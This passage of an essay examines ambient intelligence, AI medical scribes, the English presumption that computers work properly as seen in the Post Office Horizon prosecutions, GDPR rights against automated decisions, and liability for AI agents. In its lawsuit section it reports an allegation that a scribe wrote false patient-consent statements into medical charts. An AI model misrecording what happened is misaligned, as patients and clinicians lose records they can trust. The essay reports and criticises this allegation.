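Brey argues that ambient intelligence can make people both more and less free. It can give them control over their surroundings by reducing the effort an action takes, supplying information, or doing what they want before they ask. They lose control if the system misreads them, if they have to work around its model of what they want, if it serves someone else's interests, or if others use the data it collects against them.

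David Tennenhouse, then a vice president at Intel, argued that someone surrounded by hundreds of computers cannot instruct each one, and that trying to would make that person a slow component of the machinery. Leaving small decisions to the computers would give people more time for important ones. This argument depends on small decisions remaining unimportant when a system collects them. The times at which a lodger's radiator comes on matter little individually, but a year of them could reveal that he has lost his job.

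Brey accepts that people can gain from delegating, but doubts that they can do so without losing control elsewhere. A simple system will often be wrong about what its owner wants, and one sophisticated enough to predict this correctly may use reasoning that nobody can explain. If such a system infers that its owner wants two hundred bottles of Chardonnay, she has to distrust either the system or her own sense of what she wants.

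He presents this as a threat to both positive and negative freedom, terms he takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin but uses confusingly. He defines negative freedom as acting without interference and positive freedom as being one's own master, then nearly reverses them by linking negative freedom to self-control and positive freedom to control over the environment. Put more clearly, without those terms, his argument is that a system can give people more control over a room while weakening their control over their own judgement.

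Brey's choice between a stupid system and an inscrutable one leaves out systems that do a narrow job well and are easy to correct. A corridor light that comes on for a cat, for example, takes away little of anyone's freedom. Brey also relied on critics who thought computers could not understand situations as people do, but the AI models of 2026 interpret ordinary speech well enough to weaken the "stupid" half of his dilemma. He goes too far in calling even an obedient and accurate machine "still, in a way, our master". By that reasoning, a patient who follows a good doctor's advice has a master too, yet she stays free as long as she can ask for reasons and refuse.

 

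Brey's point that these systems may serve other people's interests is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how clever the system is. He imagines a bathroom mirror that tells a man he looks tired and recommends a holiday in Hawaii, at a special price if he accepts within ten minutes. Understanding him better would just help the mirror sell him more holidays. A system's user may also not be its owner. In an office, the employer usually owns the sensors, so the sensors are likely to serve the employer's needs first.

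### Profiles that people cannot see

In *The Challenges of Ambient Law and Legal Protection in the Profiling Era* (2010), the legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Bert-Jaap Koops argue that legal protection should be built into the technology itself, including tools that show people how their surroundings profile them. They call this "ambient law". Ambient systems treat people according to profiles, which software builds by finding correlations in data, often data about other people. An insurer might charge the lodger more because customers with similar heating patterns make more claims. He couldn't learn this from his own data, because the pattern comes from other customers' data. He can't contest a profile if he doesn't know that it has affected him, and written law usually depends on somebody noticing a wrong and complaining.

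One objection to building legal rules into machines is that programmers would have to decide in advance what words such as "reasonable" mean, and that people could not break a rule the machine enforces and then argue their case in court. Hildebrandt later answered that legal protection by design must itself let people contest the result. That is a good requirement, but it brings back the need for human judgement that the built-in rule was supposed to reduce.

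A second difficulty is the number of profiles. People who ignore terms and conditions would probably ignore a hundred notices a day about how the systems in each room had classified them. In *Designing Ambient Intelligent Scenarios to Promote Discussion of Human Values*, Little and Briggs (2005) ask whether people should decide whom to trust each time or leave this to software agents that act on their preferences. In one of their scenarios, a man with epilepsy falls and loses consciousness. His agents send his medical history to the emergency services but tell his running club only that he will miss training. This works because he set the permissions beforehand, but it also requires him to trust the agents.

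Nor does every remedy depend on the affected person noticing. A regulator could compare thousands of insurance quotes and find a pattern that no single customer could see. (European law also gives people some rights against automated decisions, which are of most use to those who know that one has taken place.)

### Bystanders and consent

The family chose the heating system, read something about it and can remove it. The lodger may have moved in after it was installed, and a dinner guest is around it for one evening. Both are bystanders, and asking for their consent works badly.

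A guest has to consent before a sensor registers her, but the sensor does so as she walks in. She also needs a reasonable way to refuse. Brey quotes the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich, who thought that asking for consent comes "dangerously close to blackmailing" when people can avoid the sensors in a public building only by staying out of it. People sharing a room may also disagree about what they accept. A heating system can choose a temperature between two preferences, but there is no similar compromise over whether a microphone records a conversation.

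Notice has similar limits. A guest can learn from a sign by the door that there are sensors, but not what software will infer from their readings, and any response is up to her. Restrictions on collecting and keeping data that apply whether or not anyone consents suit bystanders better. If the sensors detect only warmth and delete their readings after a day, the guest has some protection even if she never sees the sign.

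Software that takes notes in meetings has already led to disputes of this kind. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes a complaint alleging that a notetaking bot made by Granola joined video calls without the participants' knowledge.

### AI scribes in the consulting room

An AI scribe records a patient's visit and drafts the medical note, so the doctor can look at the patient instead of a keyboard. The patient is partly a bystander. She didn't choose the software, but the doctor can ask her before switching it on.

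*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that doctors at Stanford record the conversation with a phone app. Within minutes, a draft note appears in the patient's record, with sections for the history of the illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. Another section states that the doctor notified the patient and reviewed the note. Gerke and Simon (2025) explain in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* that early versions of such tools typically sent the recording and note to an outside company for a person to review. Newer versions skip this step, which leaves the doctor as the main check on the draft.

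Dictation software types what a doctor chooses to say. An AI scribe also interprets a conversation, so it can leave out details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent something, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because nothing in the note reminds the doctor of what is missing. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products and found omissions in the output of all six.

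### Time saved and errors made

The trial in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two scribes or work as usual for two months. Doctors with the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no clear difference. Both scribe groups scored better on measures of burnout and workload, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits may be larger than the average. Doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

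*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, which linked adopting an AI scribe to 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, this is 48 seconds a patient, so spending one more minute checking each note would cancel the saving.

In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study compared clinicians before and after they got the tool, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for something new. A randomised trial of 66 clinicians, announced in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, provides stronger evidence. It found less exhaustion but no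 significant gain in professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of the wider literature, describes the effect on workload as real but variable, and the quality of the studies as generally low.

Evidence on the quality of the notes is less encouraging. UW Medicine (2026) reports that researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five staged visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. The AI notes scored lower, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The scribes had particular trouble with background noise and masked clinicians, according to The Hospitalist. In the trial of 66 clinicians, by contrast, notes averaged between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5 on each aspect of quality. The scores are hard to compare because the two studies used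 different scales, and one used staged visits while the other took place in working clinics. A doctor who corrects the AI notes could also close part of the gap.

### What patients agree to

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied 18 clinicians and 103 patients of a New York health system who had experience with AI scribes. Of the patients, 77 were comfortable with their doctor using one, but 61 did not want the vendor to have their data. At least 35 must have held both views, although scribes commonly send the audio to the vendor's servers.

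The amount of information also mattered, with 82% of patients consenting after a brief description but only 55% after a fuller one that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved. Some of those who consented after the brief description evidently had not pictured what they were agreeing to, though a long description may also put people off by sounding alarming. The patients were volunteers on a paid survey platform, more than 80% of them were graduates, and some of the questions were hypothetical, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

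Many patients said they consented because they trusted their doctor, but many of the doctors were unsure how the vendor stored or secured the data. A patient may therefore rely on her doctor's judgement of the software when the doctor has never assessed it.

Recording can also change what patients say. About 35% expected to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 41% when discussing sexual health and 51% when discussing illegal activity. CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health staff at the American health provider Kaiser have called for more safeguards on such recordings.

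Gerke and Simon discuss an imagined patient, XY, who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some new symptoms. XY declines to be recorded, on a form that promises that refusing will not affect care. At the clinic, an assistant says that most patients consent, and the doctor says that she relies on the recording tool and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in. When the doctor later asks if there is anything else, XY says no, so she never hears about the symptoms.

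### The lawsuits and the law on recording

Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, sued it in November 2025 over a visit that July. He alleges that his clinic recorded him without consent, using Abridge's note-taking software, and that he found out only by reading his medical notes. According to KPBS (2025), the suit claims that the audio went to Abridge's servers, where employees could review it, and that the software added statements to patients' charts saying they had consented, even where they had not. If that is true, a record meant to protect patients became false evidence against them, and other attempts to build legal protection into software could fail in the same way. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation, ArcaMax reports.

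Three patients brought a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian health systems, on 8 April 2026. Their complaint, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), alleges that, without informed consent, the two used Abridge's scribe to record whole consultations and sent the recordings to outside servers. The recordings allegedly included family medical histories, and therefore information about relatives who could not have been asked for consent. The complaint says only that the vendor's handling "may involve" access for purposes such as improving its models. According to Developments Today's *A fast-growing clinical AI tool faces a legal test*, Sutter replied that it evaluates and uses technology in line with the law, and MemorialCare declined to comment.

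All of these are allegations. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that the Sharp case was still open in April 2026, and no ruling on the claims in either case seems to have become public by early December. EMARKETER adds that Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for asking permission, so the courts may have to examine what each clinic did with it.

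The outcome in California will not settle the matter elsewhere, because state laws differ. In 34 states, only one party to a conversation has to consent to recording it, so the doctor's agreement is generally enough. The other 16 either require everyone's consent, as California does, or have mixed rules, which may depend, for example, on whether people are talking face to face or by phone. Gerke and Simon think the doctrine of informed consent probably doesn't oblige doctors to mention a scribe either, since it covers treatments and procedures. So in much of the country, a patient may have no clear legal right to be told.

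Consent to a recording may also not cover every later use of it. Gerke and Simon cite a chiropractor whose patients had agreed to recordings for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretap law. In *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin reports on a suit alleging that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products.

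Patients may not be able to get recordings of their visits. In one of the first American rulings on the question, a Washington judge held in 2026 that a patient had no right to the audio of a visit, comparing it to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The comparison is imperfect because the audio includes what the patient said, not only what the doctor chose to write down. It may also be the only way to show that the scribe left something out. Without it, a patient who remembers mentioning chest pain has only her memory to challenge a note that her doctor has approved.

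## When the law presumes that a system is right, and how people can contest it

A patient who says that a scribe left out her chest pain is disputing a record she cannot check. People accused of crimes can be in the same position, and the outcome may then depend on who has to prove whether the record is right. Rules about who must prove this are one way the law expresses trust in machines. A court that presumes a computer was working accepts its output without proof until somebody produces evidence of a fault. The effect is much like Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, except that the rule binds even a judge who has doubts about computers.

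### How the burden of proof moved

England and Wales once had the opposite rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence had to show there was no good reason to think misuse of the computer had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

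In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It took the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from wrong data that people have typed in. It also pointed out that someone who receives a printout from another firm's computer may have no idea how that computer was running. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. In a trial, the burden moves like this:

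1. The prosecution presents the output, such as an account with £20,000 missing. It doesn't have to call anyone to say that the software works.
2. The court presumes that the computer was working properly.
3. The defendant can produce evidence that the software may have been faulty.
4. If she does, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.
5. Whatever happens about the computer, the jury must still be sure that she is guilty.

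The defendant only has to show that there *may* have been a fault, but even that can be impossible if the other side holds all the records.

### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across Britain. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, used it to record every sale and payment. Horizon then calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the subpostmaster's contract generally required her to make up the shortfall.

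Some of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen froze and she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so her accounts showed £32,000 arriving and a shortfall of £24,000.

Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office prosecuted most of them itself, so in those cases it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

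To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence that a fault might have caused the shortfall in her branch. She had no direct access to three kinds of record that could have helped: the full data on her transactions, Fujitsu's log of known errors, and the record of changes its engineers had made remotely to branch accounts. For years the Post Office denied that remote changes were possible.

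In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Her lawyers had asked for more of Horizon's records than they received. Their expert could suggest faults that might have occurred, but he could not show that any had.

The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose Horizon's problems, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to explain. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

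Volume 1 of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covers the harm people suffered and their compensation. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. Williams also found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

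### Why a reliable system can still be a poor witness

Although computers usually work, the presumption can often be wrong in the cases that reach court, because those cases aren't a random sample of a system's output. Suppose that in one month, a software fault creates a false shortfall in 10 of 10,000 branches, and the subpostmaster steals money in another 10. The software creates no false shortfall in 99.9% of branches, but investigators look only at the 20 where money seems to be missing, and in half of those the subpostmaster has done nothing wrong.

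These figures are invented, but the same problem affects any system that selects people for investigation. The system's overall reliability matters less than how often it makes errors that look like evidence of guilt.

The presumption was only part of what went wrong with Horizon. Prosecutors have a separate duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office did not meet it. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often in the hope of avoiding a theft charge, so no court tested the evidence against them. The presumption made these failures more likely, because prosecutors have less reason to look into a system's faults if they don't have to prove that it works. It also gave defendants more reason to plead guilty, since they couldn't prove anything about the system themselves.

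Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that a store detective could vouch for a shop's tills, and said an expert would rarely be necessary. The Post Office could have met a similar standard by calling someone from Fujitsu. The jury that convicted Misra had heard from a Fujitsu engineer called by the Post Office.

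Some related cases remain unresolved. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which also had faults. When the Lords debated computer evidence in March 2026, the first appeal against a Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

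### The case for keeping the presumption

The main argument for the presumption is practical. The previous government made it in April 2024, in a passage quoted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*: "Almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent". If prosecutors had to prove that every phone, camera and breath-testing machine was working, trials would take longer and cost more. Victims and defendants held in prison before trial would wait longer for justice. Guilty drivers could also demand this proof just to cause delay.

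Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on technology and a member of the House of Lords, replied that if computer evidence is everywhere, that is a reason not to leave it "above the law". Her reply explains why the rule matters but doesn't make changing it less of a burden, and experience abroad is more helpful on that point. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, that described stricter rules elsewhere. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said that criminal justice in these countries had not "ground to a halt". These brief descriptions don't show how much proof courts demand in practice, though, and section 69 also looked strict on paper.

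British payment law already puts the burden of proof on the party that runs the computer. If Ana denies authorising a payment, her bank has to prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment and that no technical breakdown affected it. The bank's record that someone used her login is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. Banks can handle vast numbers of payments under this rule because few customers dispute a payment. This suggests that a duty to prove reliability is workable if it applies only when somebody raises a real challenge.

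### Different rules for different machines

Most reform proposals would exempt simple devices. The UK government proposed covering software-generated evidence, including accounts from systems like Horizon and the results of automated fraud detection. It would exclude material that a device "merely captured or recorded", such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts.

Breathalysers don't fit this distinction well, because they also generate evidence when they calculate a result from a sensor reading. A better reason to exempt them is that they do one narrow job and a technician can test them with a sample of known alcohol concentration. Nobody could test Horizon that way, because its faults depended on rare combinations of events across thousands of branches.

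PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on the use of probabilistic systems in criminal justice, proposed three tiers of scrutiny. Regulated devices that follow fixed rules would get the least, semi-automated technologies more, and complex probabilistic systems the most. It also proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution and its expert witnesses. An AI agent would presumably belong in the top tier. If Ana's agent recorded "user approved this payment", the note would be the output of a complex system, even though it looks like an ordinary receipt.

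The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) set out a proposed federal Rule 707 for machine output offered without an expert witness. Output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to pass the same reliability test as an expert's evidence. The rule would exempt "simple scientific instruments". The committee reviewed the proposal again in May 2026. Utah's own Rule 707 took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

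None of these categories gives a defendant the records she needs. In the March debate, Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. In 2020, the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues had suggested requiring the party relying on a system to disclose the system's known errors and the records of how it is managed. Such disclosure would cost much less than proving that the software works, because a well-run organisation already keeps a list of faults. It would also have addressed the subpostmasters' difficulty more directly than section 69 did.

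### Where reform stands

The government took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity, argued that such safeguards would matter even more as AI and deepfakes reached the courts. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister suggested there might be another way forward, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* records.

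On 10 March she proposed a more flexible version. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

| Rule | What the prosecution has to show | What the defendant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69 (until 2000) | The computer was working, or its faults did not matter | Nothing at first |
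| Today's presumption | Nothing, unless there is evidence of a fault | The software may have been faulty |
| March 2026 amendment | The evidence is reliable, if there is a reasonable challenge | There are reasonable grounds for a challenge |

According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, because the minister planned to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. Arbuthnot said he was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but called it an "absurdity" to keep presuming that computer evidence is reliable. The bill became law without the change.

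The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the subject on 1 May 2026. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly. Members approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The draft was meant to help courts comply with existing law on business records and on computer output that depends on information people have supplied. That is a narrower aim than abolishing the presumption.

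Procedure rules may be unable to do much more. At its next meeting, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law still governs that. The presumption is also part of the common law, so the same limit probably applies to it. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made in June, leave the hearsay rules unchanged. No later rule on computer evidence seems to have appeared by early December, so the presumption still stands.

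### Rights against automated decisions

The presumption applies once a dispute reaches court, but most people harmed by a computer's decision never go to court. European data protection law gives them other rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a benefit or an online loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this restriction to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour on the basis of automated processing alone.

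An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, the second-largest penalty under European privacy law according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. The authority found that Uber had neither informed the drivers properly nor provided adequate human review (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln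 euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber said it would appeal.

The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The fine may change what companies do, but it came more than three years too late to help a driver who needed that week's income.

### When a score counts as a decision

Suppose Ana's agent pays the gas bill late, a credit agency lowers her score, and a bank then refuses her a loan. The credit agency can say it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The bank can say it doesn't know how the score was calculated, which would leave Ana with nobody to ask for an explanation.

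The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A person at the lender may look at each application, but if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, the agency has in effect made the decision. The legal test of who decided therefore depends on how much the lender defers to the score, and psychologists treat such deference as a weakness in human checking.

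The test is vague because it sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases is probably drawing strongly on it, but a bank that combines it with salary and savings might not be. A high rate of agreement can also be misleading, because a careful lender who assessed every application independently would often reach the same decision as one who followed an accurate score.

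### What people can have explained

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the same court explained this right in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

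The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

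Such explanations are most useful when the method itself is bad. If the Australian government had told Maya that it had spread her annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, she could have seen the mistake at once. Explanations are less useful when the system has a hidden fault. Horizon's method of comparing the cash in a branch with its recorded transactions was sensible, and even a clear explanation of it would not have helped Misra, who needed the error log.

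### British and European changes

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026. UK law now permits most significant automated decisions, as long as organisations tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. Under the EU rule, a company needs a permitted ground before it automates a decision, whereas the British rule relies mostly on people complaining afterwards.

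The European Commission proposed its own amendments to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a wider package (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). EU data protection authorities had read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The Commission wanted to reword it as a list of cases where automated decisions are allowed, and to make clear that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed their position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They now have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so Article 22 still applies in its original form.

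### Whether human review helps

All these rules depend on a person who can change the result. If that person simply confirms the system's decision, the review is worthless and may even leave the applicant worse off than having no review. A bank that presents this confirmation as a human decision can claim that Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant then loses the right to contest the result under it. The data protection authorities' guidelines therefore require meaningful involvement, "not a token review". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to another dispute about Uber's removal of drivers and found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic.

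The Horizon cases show the danger of relying too much on human involvement. Investigators, prosecutors, judges and juries all considered the cases, so Article 22 would have helped little even if it had been in force throughout. They lacked evidence that could have led them to doubt Horizon's accounts.

A reviewer is more useful if she has information that the program lacked. Suppose a bank's program refuses 1,000 loans, 50 of them wrongly. If staff recheck every refusal using the same data and catch 14% of the errors (about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands), they will correct seven. Now suppose staff review only contested refusals. Of the 50 people wrongly refused, 25 contest the decision, as do 75 others, and all of them send documents that the program never had. If these documents help staff catch 80% of the errors in this group, they will correct 20 after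 only 100 reviews.

These figures are invented. The second method fails if people don't know they can complain. If fewer than nine of the 50 complained, checking every refusal would correct at least as many errors. The second method also doesn't help the 25 people who don't complain, who may have the least time or confidence.

A regulator can't tell from the number of reversals alone whether reviewers are doing their job. A reversal rate of 1% would be about right for a program that is wrong 1% of the time, but far too low for one that is wrong 20% of the time. The regulator would learn more by slipping files with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they correct.

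## Who is legally liable for what a system does

Reversing a bad decision does not pay for the damage it has already done. Suppose Ana's household agent reads a forged email saying that the gas supplier has changed banks, and sends £1,400 to a thief. The supplier never gets the money and eventually cuts off the gas. In January a pipe freezes and bursts, ruining her lodger's furniture. Nobody can find the thief, so Ana, the lodger, the bank that offers the agent or the firm that built it must bear the losses.

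A lawyer would ask whose payment it was, then whether anyone was careless, and then whether the agent was a defective product. The answers can differ between the missing £1,400 and the furniture.

### Whose payment it was

In most countries the payment would count as Ana's. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, these programs can make a binding contract even if nobody knew about it at the time. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national legislation. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

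Ana still owes the gas supplier £1,400 because she paid the wrong person. She may have a better claim against her bank. British banks must reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, but regulators wrote those rules for the deception of people, and this thief deceived only her agent.

Under an optional exception in the model law, the other side can't rely on a system's action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. If Ana's agent ordered 400 boilers for one house, for example, the seller could hardly insist on delivering them. The exception doesn't help if the agent orders one overpriced boiler, because the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake.

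What a party knew is harder to establish when programs dealt with each other. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut off its market data. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold ether on the exchange for 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. A party that makes a contract by mistake can sometimes escape it if the other side knew of the mistake, so Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, up to the time of the trades. He had set the extreme price as a fallback in case market data failed, not to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that such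 a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test works for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as B2C2's did. It gives little guidance about an agent built on a large AI model, because no programmer decided in advance what the agent would do with a forged email. Mance's test would be easier to apply.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. Another page of the site said that he couldn't, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable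 submission", since it seemed to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Air Canada had chosen to put the chatbot on its website, and Moffatt had no way of knowing which part of the site to believe. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts.

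### Why software is not an agent in law

Engineers call Ana's program an agent, but in law an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and owes the principal loyalty. Software can't agree to anything, own anything or be a defendant. American and English lawyers generally treat it as a tool, so Ana acts through the program much as she would through a fax machine.

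Agency law can still supply useful analogies. Suppose Ana has let the program renew her energy contracts for years, but has privately instructed it never to sign for more than 12 months. If it signs for 24, the supplier can argue that she made the program look authorised, which lawyers call apparent authority. If she discovers that the program has bought an expensive boiler and decides to keep it, she has in effect approved the purchase (ratification).

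The analogy fails when somebody has to pay for a wrong. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the person she misled. An employer is liable for an employee's careless driving because the employee broke a duty to take care. A program has no such duty, so it commits no wrong for which Ana or the bank could be liable as an employer would be. A legislature or court could decide to judge a program's conduct as if a person had done it, and make whoever deployed it pay. That may be sensible, but it would be a new rule rather than an application of existing agency law.

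### What counts as careless

A person suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused them harm. The lodger could argue that Ana should have set a spending limit or read the supplier's warning letters. He could also argue that the bank should have compared the name on the new account with the supplier's.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a name check costs the bank 2p per payment, and without it one payment in 10,000 sends £1,400 to a thief. If the check stops all of these, it saves an average of 14p per payment, so leaving it out is careless. If the agent improves until it makes this mistake only once in 100,000 payments, the check saves 1.4p per payment, and leaving it out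 is no longer careless.

Negligence claims become harder to win as systems improve. A customer harmed by a rare mistake loses just as much as before, but there may be nobody legally at fault.

Another difficulty for Ana is that courts in England and America usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. Moffatt had one, as the airline's customer. Ana has one with the bank, though she would probably rely on their contract instead. British consumer law requires a business to provide its services with reasonable care and skill, and the bank can't remove that duty in its terms and conditions. She may have no contract with the developer. The lodger avoids the rule on financial loss because his furniture is physical property, but his only contract is with Ana.

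### When the product is at fault

Product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) explains the two tests Florida's courts use to decide whether a product is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

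Foreseeable use matters for any system that shares control with a person. If manufacturers can foresee that users will trust a system too much, that overtrust may be a reason to call the design defective as well as to blame the user. A Miami jury had to weigh these two reasons against each other in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### The crash at Key Largo

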